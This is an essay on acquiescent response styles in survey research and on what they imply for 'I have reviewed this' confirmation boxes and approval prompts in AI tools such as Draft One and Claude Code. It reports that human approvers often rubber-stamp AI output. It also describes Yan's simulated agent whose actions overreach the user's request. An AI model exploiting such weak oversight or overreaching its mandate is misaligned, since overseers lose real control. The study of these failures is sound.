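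*An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research* (Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues, 2009) summarises several earlier studies that linked acquiescence to culture. They include Smith (2004), which treated acquiescence as part of a culture's way of communicating, and Johnson and colleagues (2005), which compared 19 countries. The studies found more acquiescence in countries that were poorer, more collectivist and looser about social norms. Some linked uncertainty avoidance, a culture's discomfort with ambiguity, to more acquiescence, and others linked it to less.

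Acquiescence was higher in countries with lower power distance, where people were less willing to accept differences in rank. If people agreed out of respect for status, we would expect the opposite.

Fischer and colleagues then tried using unrelated questionnaires instead of opposite statements. They collected average scores from published studies of anxiety, self-esteem, general health, motivation at school, commitment to an employer, fairness at work and leadership, and added existing measures of acquiescence. A country has no obvious reason to score high on both anxiety and self-esteem, so if some countries score high on everything, response style is a more likely explanation than content.

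Countries that scored high on one measure had only a slight tendency to score high on others. The average correlation between countries' scores on different measures was .096 (95% confidence interval .046 to .146). That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats 153 correlations as independent when they all come from the same 18 measures. Some measures also overlap in content, such as the three on fairness at work, so even this small average may not be due entirely to response style.

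Fischer and colleagues combined the measures into one score for each of 41 countries. Scores were higher in poorer countries (a correlation of −.39 with economic output) and in less democratic ones (between −.42 and −.63, depending on the democracy index). They suggest that agreeing may be a form of compliance. A person who has learned to be cautious with officials may be cautious with a questionnaire too. This might also explain Rammstedt and colleagues' result for corruption.

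But the same scores were also higher in countries where an earlier personality study had collected poorer data (the correlation with data quality was −.50). The index of data quality covered missing answers, people who gave the same answer to every item, and the adequacy of the translation. Part of what looks like a national habit of agreeing may therefore be bad translation or careless answering, both of which could be more common in poorer countries.

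The effect of culture on acquiescence also seems to depend on the form of the question. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016), in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, studied 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. With ordinary rating scales, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that value harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence. When people instead compared themselves with short portraits of other people, it was strongest in cultures that value self-reliance and consistency. If acquiescence were a fixed national habit, it would have been strongest in the same cultures both times.

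### Latino respondents in the United States

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems, because everyone lives under the same government and usually knows about the same public issues. Several American studies have found that Latino respondents acquiesce more than non-Latino white respondents.

Davis, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Latino Survey Respondents Acquiesce?*, surveyed 400 Mexican American, Puerto Rican, Cuban American and non-Latino white people by telephone. The 21 interviewers also filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Acquiescence was higher among people who were older, had less education, used Spanish or felt closer to Latino culture. Among Latinos, it was highest for Cuban Americans. The social distance between respondent and interviewer made no difference, nor did the interviewer's education, gender or experience. This is further evidence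 against the idea that people agree out of deference to a higher-status interviewer, although 21 interviewers may be too few to detect a modest effect.

A similar pattern had appeared in *Survey response styles, acculturation, and culture* (2011), a telephone survey of 288 Mexican Americans. People who used more Spanish acquiesced more, but those who cared more about preserving Mexican culture, or spent more time with other Mexican Americans, did not. People who placed more value on family loyalty (*familismo*) or on smooth, pleasant relations with others (*simpatía*) also acquiesced more.

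If people who use more Spanish also answered in Spanish, the finding about them is hard to interpret because they answered a translation. Researchers could separate the effects of language and culture by randomly assigning bilingual people to a language. Answering in Spanish doesn't always produce more favourable answers in patient surveys. *How responding in Spanish affects CAHPS results*, a paper on a widely used family of American health-care surveys, describes the findings as inconsistent and cites one study in which answers in English were more positive on seven of nine questions. Those answers also reflect the care patients received, so they are only indirect evidence about acquiescence.

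The evidence on cultural values may be partly circular too. *Individual-Level Cultural Factors and Use of Survey Response Styles* (Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that, among 1,296 Latino survey respondents, those who scored high on a combined measure of social attentiveness acquiesced more. The measure included *simpatía*, respect for elders and sincerity, along with both collectivism and individualism. Someone who endorses both of those last two may value attention to others in every form, or may just be agreeing with everything.

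*The Influence of Item Characteristics on Acquiescence among Latino Survey Respondents* reports on another telephone survey of 400 Latinos and non-Latino whites, in which wording also mattered. Respondents acquiesced less when statements were ambiguous or contained a negation. This contradicts an argument that Fischer and colleagues attribute to Ray, that ambiguity increases acquiescence. It is also hard to reconcile with the older studies in which people agreed more with difficult questions.

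### From a country to a person

These averages are a poor guide to individuals. In Rammstedt and colleagues' data, 85% of the variation in acquiescence was between people in the same country. Suppose one country is above the European average by one standard deviation of the country scores, and another is equally far below it. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing that a random person from the first country acquiesces more than a random person from the second would be wrong about 28% of the time. If the second country were average, the guess would be wrong about 38% of the time.

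A pattern between countries can also be missing or reversed among the people within them. Similarly, Posten and Steinmetz found a link between trust and agreement within countries, but the link was not significant between countries. Fischer and colleagues say that their results apply only to groups, so the link they found between acquiescence and weak democracy doesn't show that a person who feels less free is more likely to agree.

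### Person, situation and culture together

Lechner, Partsch and colleagues (2019) tried to bring these findings into one framework in *Individual, situational, and cultural correlates of acquiescent responding*. They propose that acquiescence depends on the person (age, education and values), the situation (such as whether the interview is private and whether the respondent is interested) and the culture (social norms and economic development). In their view, all three work through people's capacity to process the question and through a deferential style of communication, which combines the effort and deference accounts.

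A study of 90,347 World Values Survey participants in 60 countries found more acquiescence among people over 55, people with less education, and people who valued conformity and tradition. Acquiescence was also considerably higher in countries with stronger norms of deference. This conflicts with the earlier finding that linked acquiescence to low power distance, perhaps because the studies measured deference differently.

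The data support the view that both personality and culture affect who agrees, but the evidence that the interview situation matters is weaker. People acquiesced slightly less in private interviews, but the difference disappeared once Lechner and colleagues controlled for respondents' characteristics. Respondents who showed more interest in the interview acquiesced more, although the effort account predicts that they would acquiesce less. Men also acquiesced more than women, which the researchers hadn't expected, but gender explained practically nothing in Rammstedt and colleagues' European data.

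The results can't distinguish between the two mechanisms, since both predict more acquiescence among people with less schooling. That pattern appears in large samples from many countries, although it was absent or reversed in Cruz and colleagues' American online panels. But schooling is a weak predictor, explaining only 3% of the differences in acquiescence between individuals in Rammstedt and colleagues' study.

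An experiment gives better evidence that the situation matters. Rammstedt reports that she and her colleagues gave 2,234 people in the United States and Britain either a standard 60-item personality questionnaire or a version in simpler words. For example, "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" became "Is caring". People differed less in how much they acquiesced when the wording was simpler. Offering four answer options instead of five made no difference. Since both versions asked about the same traits, some of the apparent difference between yea-sayers and other people must have come from how hard the sentences were.

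## What do these explanations predict for an "I have reviewed this recommendation" box?

A loan officer at a British bank might use software that assesses credit applications. It recommends refusing a woman who wants £12,000 for a van, and shows a score and three reasons. Her payslips and bank statements are in another tab. To file the refusal, the officer has to click "Submit", which stays grey until he ticks a box labelled "I have reviewed this recommendation".

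The bank has a legal reason to want that tick. UK law imposes extra safeguards on significant decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In draft guidance from March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making) says that the person involved should take the relevant data into account and have the authority to change the outcome. They should do this for every decision, because spot checks leave some decisions with no human involvement. A box on every file is an easy way for the bank to claim that its staff meet these conditions.

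The bank learns something from the box only if officers leave it blank when they haven't reviewed the recommendation.

### Real examples

Police officers already sign statements of this kind. Axon, an American body camera company, sells an AI tool called Draft One that writes police reports from the cameras' audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer edits the draft and then must type their name under a statement before submitting the report or copying the full text. The default statement includes the words "I have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits". It also says the officer believes the report is accurate and is willing to testify to that. Police departments can change the wording.

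Some laws require similar statements. Under the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), anyone who uses generative AI to write a police report must certify that they have "read and reviewed" it for accuracy. California's SB 524, as reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, requires the officer to verify by signature that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

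Clinicians make "I have reviewed this" statements about AI-drafted medical notes. *Introducing*, a guide to AI note-taking from the Texas university UTHealth Houston, gives a "typical compliant statement" in which the clinician confirms having "reviewed and verified" the record, after which the note is final.

Several of these statements make more than one claim. An officer who has read all of a report but doubts one detail can't sign only part of Axon's statement, and rejecting all of it would mean not filing the report. "I have reviewed this recommendation" at least makes only one claim.

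### How the box differs from a survey question

Like an agree-disagree question, the box presents a ready-made statement and an easy way to accept it, but it usually has no "disagree" option. The loan officer can't report that he hasn't reviewed the application. He can only leave the box blank, which could equally mean that he is still reading, has gone to lunch or has passed the file to a colleague.

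The loan officer also can't file anything until he ticks the box, whereas survey respondents move on to the next question whichever answer they choose. If he hasn't reviewed the case, he has to review it now, leave it unfinished or tick anyway. Ticking is so much easier than refusing that a high rate of ticks needs no special psychological explanation.

The statement is about what users have just done, which they should know better than the details of an old political controversy. That should make acquiescence less likely, since estimates of it are low on personality questionnaires, where people also describe themselves. But the people in Conrad and colleagues' interviews readily confirmed suggestions about what they had just been thinking.

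The officer also sees the same sentence every time. If he handles 40 files a day for 220 days a year, he ticks the box 8,800 times a year. Survey researchers have studied how people tire over dozens of different questions, but that research is a poor guide to how people respond to one sentence repeated thousands of times.

Finally, a false tick can have more serious consequences than a false survey answer. Someone who falsely tells a pollster that they have visited the International Space Station risks, at most, losing a small payment. Axon's software logs the officer's signature as a "liability disclosure", and UTHealth Houston's *Trust but verify* lists clinicians attesting to inaccurate information among the compliance risks of AI-drafted notes. The threat should discourage false ticks, but only if somebody is likely to discover them, and probably nobody will ask whether the officer read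 a recommendation that was right.

### Two explanations that need no acquiescence

When the loan officer ticks the box without reviewing the file, he skips the review and then says he did it. The effort account can explain only why he skips the review. In a survey, agreeing saves the work of thinking about the answer, but deciding whether one has reviewed a file takes hardly any work. He ticks the box because the software won't let him continue otherwise.

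Deference could lead the officer to skip the review, because he trusts a system his bank chose, or to tick the box, because his manager expects it. A response style explains only the tick, since a general tendency to say "yes" gives him no reason to skip the review.

Habit is a simpler explanation for the tick. People who lock their front door every morning often can't remember later whether they did. Similarly, someone who has ticked a box in the same corner of the screen thousands of times may do it without reading the words, in which case they aren't agreeing with the statement.

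Skipping the review may also be a sensible bet. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, models a worker who should stop checking only when the AI's error rate falls below a threshold. In a simplified version, where checking finds every error, the worker should check if:

*error rate × cost of a missed error > cost of checking*

Suppose checking an application takes 5 minutes and a missed error leads to 250 minutes of complaints and extra work for the officer. Checking saves him time only if the AI is wrong on more than 2% of applications. If it is wrong on 1%, each check takes 5 minutes and saves him an average of 2.5. *Counting the Bandages* also cites experiments in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes.

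But the officer can only estimate the AI's error rate from recommendations he has checked, as *Counting the Bandages* points out. If he stops checking in March and an update doubles the error rate in June, he may not notice. His calculation also leaves out the effect on the woman who wants the van. If a wrong refusal takes up 1,000 minutes of her time and his combined, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and he should still be checking. Even when skipping the review is a good bet, the statement "I have reviewed this recommendation" is still false.

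### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When empty ticks should be more common | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | On hard cases, under time pressure and after many cases in a row | Users review hard cases as often as easy ones, however tired they are |
| Deference | When an employer or trusted system asks, and among junior staff | It makes no difference who asks |
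| Response style | Among the same people, on every tool and every kind of case | People who tick readily on one tool don't do so on another |
| Habit | After long use of the same box in the same place | Redesigning the box makes no difference |
| Sensible bet | When the AI is rarely wrong, checking is slow and mistakes are cheap | Telling users the AI's error rate makes no difference |

Testing any of these predictions requires an independent record of whether the user reviewed the case, such as which documents they opened. Counting ticks isn't enough, because someone who ticks every box may have reviewed every case.

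Effort and habit both predict that, with repetition, the officer will more often tick the box without reviewing the recommendation. After a holiday, he has more energy but probably still has the habit, so a drop in these empty ticks would suggest that effort was the cause. Moving the box to another part of the screen should interrupt the habit but won't make him less tired, so a drop after that change would suggest habit.

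Hard cases help to distinguish effort from habit, because a habitual tick doesn't depend on how hard the case is. They are less useful for testing the sensible bet. Suppose the AI's error rate rises from 1% to 5% on a complicated application, so that a check saves the officer an average of 12.5 minutes. He should check if checking takes 10 minutes, but not if it takes 15.

The experience of two Utah agencies hints that some of the time AI saves is time people would otherwise spend checking its work. Draft One has an optional setting that inserts absurd errors, such as a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer has to remove before filing the report. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that the Summit County Sheriff's Office considered this setting necessary to make sure its deputies read the drafts. With the setting on,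 however, the time savings were less impressive, and the office decided not to keep the software. In Heber City, where the setting was off, the police chief said that one sergeant had finished an hour's report in eight minutes. The two agencies may have had different officers and cases, so this comparison is only weak evidence. It fits the effort account and the sensible bet equally well.

Comparing junior and senior staff is a weak test of deference. Junior staff may find the cases harder, and then the effort account predicts the same result as deference, much as it does for people with less schooling in surveys. They may also review more carefully because they are more afraid of being caught ticking the box without reviewing. A better test would randomly vary who appears to be asking, for example by putting the chief executive's name above the box on half of the files.

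The response-style explanation supports only a modest prediction, because people's tendencies to agree on different sets of survey questions are weakly correlated. If people are no more consistent in ticking the box without reviewing, an employer couldn't reliably use their behavior in one tool to identify who would do the same in another.

### Is an empty tick a false report?

Survey respondents seem to acquiesce most when they don't know the answer, as when they are asked about unfamiliar foreign rumours, but the loan officer knows whether he opened the application. If he never opened it, his tick is a false report about his own conduct, more like a non-voter's claim to have voted than a guess about what the director of the FBI told Congress.

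If an officer hasn't reviewed the recommendation but ticks the box because the software requires it to file the case, the survey research would be much less relevant. He would tick it whatever his general tendency to agree, and he would have ticked "I have not reviewed this recommendation" if the software had required that instead.

A false report can also be an honest mistake. Krosnick describes research on people who claim to have voted when official records show that they didn't. They tend to be habitual voters who missed the latest election, and their reports become less accurate as time passes. Making people more comfortable about admitting that they hadn't voted didn't reduce the false claims, but warning them that they might be confusing two elections and encouraging them to think carefully did. So at least some of these people had probably misremembered.

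A loan officer could make the same mistake if he reviews all but two of his thirty files and ticks all thirty boxes at the end of the afternoon. He wrongly remembers reviewing the other two, so he isn't lying or yea-saying. If memory is the problem, ticks for unreviewed files should be more common when the box appears long after the review, and even a conscientious officer might give several.

The officer may also be unsure because "reviewed" is vague. It could mean reading the recommendation, reading the three reasons, comparing them with the payslips or reassessing the application from the beginning. An officer who has read the reasons and glanced at one payslip may not know whether the statement is true of him. A general tendency to say "yes" could then lead him to tick the box, just as it might lead someone to agree with a survey statement.

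The law doesn't make "reviewed" much clearer. *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed professional has "read and reviewed" them. The bill defines "artificial intelligence", "clinic" and "physician's office", but not "reviewed". The phrase "read and reviewed" suggests that reviewing involves more than reading, but the bill doesn't specify what. Utah's law defines only "artificial intelligence" and "generative artificial intelligence".

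How carefully someone reviews AI output can matter a great deal. Heber City's police chief told the city council about an AI-drafted report that said an officer had turned into a frog, because a Harry Potter film had been playing in the background. Anyone skimming the report would catch that, but they might not notice if the AI had attributed the suspect's words to the victim.

The best evidence that people disagree about what counts as a review comes from recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the ICO dealt with thought their automated tools only supported human decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that, in practice, the employers were using the tools to make decisions with no meaningful human involvement. In one of its case studies, a manager trained to review every candidate's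 score looks properly at the candidates the software marks green, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Because he has looked at every candidate, he might well say he had reviewed them all, but the ICO says he "rubber-stamped" the red rejections.

This evidence is limited because the ICO mainly describes what employers said about their hiring processes. An employer who can show meaningful human involvement avoids some legal duties, so the employers had a reason to take a generous view of how much humans were involved. Their answers also don't show that individual managers were unsure what they had done.

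Vagueness leaves room for acquiescence only in partly reviewed cases, because an officer who compared every figure or never opened the file knows whether he reviewed the recommendation. Even an officer who partly reviewed it may not be acquiescing. He may want to go home and so choose the loosest meaning of "reviewed". Showing him the opposite statement, "I have not fully reviewed this recommendation", would distinguish the two explanations, provided that accepting either statement let him continue. A yea-sayer would accept the opposite statement too, but someone who had persuaded himself that a glance was enough would reject it.

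### What a tick reveals

A box with one option can't reveal acquiescence, because the tick can't be compared with a response to the opposite statement. If officers tick 98% of the boxes, they may have reviewed 98% of the cases or very few of them.

The wording gaps of about 5 to 15 points in the three surveys that Cruz and colleagues compared don't imply that 5% to 15% of ticks are empty. Each gap combines the errors from two opposite wordings, and the box has only one. The gaps also come from people who could reject a statement without consequences, and they count all respondents, whereas an empty tick can occur only on a case that the user hasn't reviewed.

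Suppose that the bank's software makes 1,000 recommendations. Officers review 600 of them and tick the box for every one, but they also tick it for 95% of the other 400, which makes 980 ticks in all. Their manager might report that staff had reviewed 98% of the recommendations. Only 600 of the 980 ticks, or 61%, reflect a review, which is barely higher than the 60% of all recommendations that officers reviewed.

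If the officers ticked only 20% of the unreviewed recommendations, there would be 680 ticks, and 88% of them would reflect a review. The table also shows the results if officers ticked 5% or 15% of unreviewed recommendations, matching the survey figures.

| Unreviewed recommendations that officers tick | Total ticks | Ticks that reflect a review |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 980 | 61% |
| 20% | 680 | 88% |
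| 15% | 660 | 91% |
| 5% | 620 | 97% |

Survey respondents can choose "disagree" and carry on, but the loan officer can't. There is therefore no reason to expect his rate to be close to theirs, even though the survey figures would make the box look very reliable.

The value of a tick thus depends on how often people leave the box blank when they haven't done the review. Before we know whether the box was ticked, the odds that an officer reviewed a recommendation are 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1. If officers tick the box for every case they reviewed, we can find the odds after a tick by dividing 1.5 by the share of unreviewed cases they also tick. The odds rise only to about 1.6 to 1 if they tick 95% of unreviewed cases, but to 7.5 to 1 if they tick 20%.

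The manager can't work out this share from the number of ticks. If the officers had reviewed only 100 recommendations and also ticked the box for 880 of the other 900, she would still see 980 ticks, but only 10% of them would reflect a review.

### What the box can still do

A box that gives almost no information about whether anyone reviewed the recommendation can still establish who is responsible for the decision. Heber City's police chief said an officer who continually failed to review AI-drafted reports would face discipline and might lose their job. A signed statement makes it harder for such an officer to claim they didn't know they were supposed to check.

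Holding people responsible for a review is fair only if they had a realistic chance to do it. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, 40 files a day would take the loan officer ten hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites Green (2022), who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people generally couldn't perform the functions the policies gave them. With that workload, a box would shift the blame to the officer without giving him enough time to review the files.

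The box also leaves a record in Axon's log of who signed and the full text of the statement, which could matter in court. But when the digital-rights group EFF investigated Draft One in 2025, it found that the log showed only that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. Draft One didn't keep the original draft, so nobody could tell which parts the officer had changed. Axon has since added an option to keep the original, which is off by default. Comparing it with the final report would reveal any edits, but an officer who changed nothing may still have read the draft carefully.

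In its draft guidance, the ICO asks organisations to record how a person was involved in a decision, but a tick records only that somebody claimed to be involved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that an approval step may record a click before an action even though neither the click nor the person could have changed that action.

Finally, the box might remind people to do the review. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants played an online game in which they could make money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective nearly halved evasion. The other 11 made no significant difference, so the wording mattered. Neither experts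 nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best.

These people took the oath before they had a chance to cheat. The loan officer sees his statement when he is about to file the case, and by then he has usually done the review or skipped it. A form from CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, is closer to the oath. Clinicians sign it beneath a statement that they must review AI-drafted notes and treatment plans before these enter a patient's record. Draft One falls between the two because it asks police officers to review the draft once more before they type their name.

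A tick may also be a weak promise. UVA Batten School's *What's in a Name?* describes experiments by Chou, a University of Virginia researcher, in which ticking a box or typing a name carried a weaker sense of commitment than signing by hand. The tax experiment also tested oaths in a single online game, whereas the loan officer sees the same sentence 40 times a day.

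## What do people do when software asks them to confirm or approve?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of an "I have reviewed this recommendation" box in an AI tool. Such a test would show the box to a random half of users and independently record which users looked at the evidence.

CoSLR, an AI tool for writing systematic literature reviews, has a step similar to an "I have reviewed this" confirmation. AI agents draft the search strategy and the final report, and the researcher must confirm each one before the work can continue, though a single confirmation is enough. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), Islam, Sami and colleagues had 63 people try the tool for about 15 minutes, then asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two answered 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

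But Islam and colleagues didn't observe whether people read what they confirmed, and they didn't compare this kind of checkpoint with any other. Some participants may also have taken "additional" to mean beyond the checks the tool already required, in which case a careful reviewer could also give a high rating.

*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, by Yu, Chen and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment that tested a reminder rather than a confirmation. The researchers showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot's answers. Half saw versions with source labels and a note recommending that they check authoritative sources, and this group expressed a slightly stronger intention to check than the others (4.72 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale). When the researchers offered everyone a panel of source information, 42% of the reminded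 group opened it, compared with 27% of the others, but chance could explain that gap once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. The evidence that the reminder changed people's behavior is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changed their stated intentions, even though opening the panel took one tap.

There is much more evidence about other things that people click in order to get on with their work.

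### Agreeing to terms without reading them

Accepting a website's terms is like ticking the loan officer's box in that the person can't continue without doing it. It is also easy to study because researchers can record who opened the document.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) studied how 543 people joined NameDrop, a social network invented for the study. 74% chose "quick join" and skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which should have taken about 30 minutes to read. People who opened the terms of service spent 51 seconds on them instead of 16 minutes, and Fortune (2016) reported that 98% of participants missed the "gotcha" clauses they contained. In a later study by the same researchers, 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, according to YFile, York University's news site.

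In both studies, about three-quarters of people accepted a policy they hadn't looked at. If the loan officer behaved the same way, his tick would be almost no evidence of review.

The loan officer has better reasons to read than the people shown the NameDrop terms did, though. His bank pays him to read the file, and he can change the outcome. Reading both NameDrop documents would have taken about 46 minutes, and nobody could have negotiated the terms afterwards. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* similarly notes that "Don't Accept" isn't a real choice if the software then won't load. Skipping the text may be sensible in such cases, and it saves effort. Agreeing to terms without reading them also isn't a false report unless the button includes the words "I have read".

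An older field experiment provides better evidence for habit. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that people were so used to clicking through licence agreements that they blindly accepted anything similar.

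The licence-like versions may have given users the impression that they had no choice, in which case accepting was a reasonable response to a misleading design. A wish to save effort doesn't easily explain the result, because the text is just as easy to ignore in every version. A general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain it either, since people with that tendency should have been about equally common among the users of each version.

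If habit is the right explanation, people can carry it from one confirmation box to others that look similar. A new loan officer might start the job with years of practice at ticking boxes without reading them. A fall in his careful reviews over the first months would then understate the effect of habit, because he already had some of the habit when he started.

Small differences in effort also matter. For *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, a preliminary draft, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the design of cookie notices. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even when nothing in the design pushed them to. The most effective manipulative design hid the other options behind one extra click. The loan officer's alternative to ticking the box is several minutes of reading, which takes far more effort than a click.

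### Approving what a coding agent does

An AI coding agent works through a programming task by itself, running commands and editing files. Many agents stop to ask the user's permission for some of these actions. Unlike the loan officer's box, this approval prompt lets the user refuse, and a user who approves isn't claiming to have reviewed anything. But both are supposed to make a person check before something happens.

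The largest set of figures comes from the AI company Anthropic. Its article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the approval prompts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

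We can learn very little from a high approval rate alone, because most of the commands are harmless. Suppose users wouldn't want 20 of every 1,000 commands. A perfectly careful user would approve 980, or 98%, and a user who never looked would approve all 1,000. The real figure of 97% is lower than both. Users evidently refuse some commands, but we can't tell from the rate whether they refuse the right ones.

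Anthropic's experiment deals with this problem by planting a command that everyone should refuse. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

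Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve carelessly. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, and a developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete a month of work. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, although not on what, and that should have made them more careful. The share of dangerous commands that developers refuse at work is probably not exactly 13.6%, but they would have to be much more careful than the testers for it to be reassuring.

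The fall from 17% to 5% is what both effort and habit predict. It may also fit a sensible bet. Someone who starts with no idea how often commands are dangerous, and then sees *n* harmless ones, might use an old rule of thumb from Laplace:

*chance that the next command is dangerous = 1 / (n + 2)*

After five harmless commands the estimate is 14%, and after 50 it is 1.9%. In the loan example, checking was worthwhile only if the AI was wrong more than 2% of the time, so a person facing the same trade-off would stop checking after about 50 harmless commands, even if they weren't tired.

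Part of the fall may come from differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between people who saw it early and people who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the timing. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who worked fastest and checked least from the start.

### Why do people question plans but not commands?

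Claude Code can also present a plan for the user's approval before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, 13 times the rejection rate for individual commands. If users simply tended to say "yes" to whatever the software proposed, the two rates should have been much closer.

Plans may just deserve rejection more often than single commands. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject the whole plan to change one of them. A single command usually follows from a task the user has already requested. People who ask for plans may also be more careful than those who don't. We can't tell from Anthropic's percentages how much of the contrast these differences explain.

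A survey of developers makes it less likely that the contrast is only between careful and careless people, because many described themselves as careful with one kind of AI output and casual with another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports how 203 users of coding agents said they reviewed code and approved actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 61% includes people who did this for only one type of action.

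These results are self-reported, and developers may admit more readily to skimming a prompt than to skimming code. Wu and colleagues also discarded most of their 583 submissions, including 251 that people had finished too quickly. The remaining respondents may therefore be more patient than developers in general.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than developers who didn't. Ignorance of the risk therefore seems a poor explanation for why developers skip close review. Those who knew of problems may use agents more, and so come across both more problems and more approval prompts.

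Habit can still explain the contrast if it is tied to one particular prompt. A developer may automatically approve a small prompt that appears forty times a day, but still read a plan that appears once. A response style explains the contrast less easily, because it should follow the person from one request to the next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, interprets repeated approvals as possible signs of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep the work moving, and not necessarily of greater trust in the agent.

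### Would fewer prompts make people more careful?

In an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background, those who saw fewer prompts refused fewer of the bad ones (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). This suggests that repetition is not the whole problem.

Participants supervised a simulated AI agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action individually. Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". (In a third group, a model reviewed the actions automatically.)

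The people with standing rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on most actions individually. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

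At four rules each, the 140 rules imply 35 people with standing rules. Together they faced 245 overreaching actions and blocked 97 (40%), while the group that answered every prompt must have blocked about 60%. The rules covered only 13 of the 18 actions, including all seven overreaching ones. So the people with standing rules saw fewer prompts, and a larger share of those prompts should have been refused, yet they refused less often.

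Fatigue and repetition don't predict this result. Perhaps writing the rules left people feeling they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show which feature mattered. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone or form a habit.

Even the less careful group in Yan's experiment refused a far larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants saw 7 bad actions among 18, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones. People may look harder when problems are common, as the sensible bet explanation predicts. But Yan's participants had also judged examples of each kind of action beforehand, so they may have known what to look for. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

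### Doctors who send or sign AI drafts

Doctors have stronger reasons to check than paid testers do, because a patient may act on what they send. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the replies contained errors. According to PcMED Project's summary of the experiment, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each of these four got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

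This looks like a failure to review, but a doctor could also read every word of a reply and miss the mistake. She could then truthfully tick "I have reviewed this reply" and send something harmful.

Ninety percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, which is consistent with either a reasonable decision to rely on them or misplaced trust. Acquiescence may have raised the figure if the researchers asked an agree-disagree question, as the summary's wording suggests. Long habit is a less likely explanation for the doctors' behavior because 18 messages gave them little time to form one, although they may have brought habits from other software.

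The experiment also didn't include doctors who wrote their own replies, who might have made some of the same mistakes. A randomized simulation of diagnosis, reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, shows how much this can matter. The AI's suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and their first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of those (57%). In other consultations, the AI ran in the background, hidden from the doctors. It was wrong in 47 of these, and the doctors made the same mistake in 19 (40%).

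At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matching errors would have happened without the AI's suggestion. The odds of a matching error were about twice as high when doctors saw the suggestion, but this difference isn't statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from slightly lower odds to five times higher.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies. Ignoring a draft took no effort, and they could write their own reply or send none. Such low use when declining was easy fits the idea that people tick compulsory boxes largely because they have no alternative.

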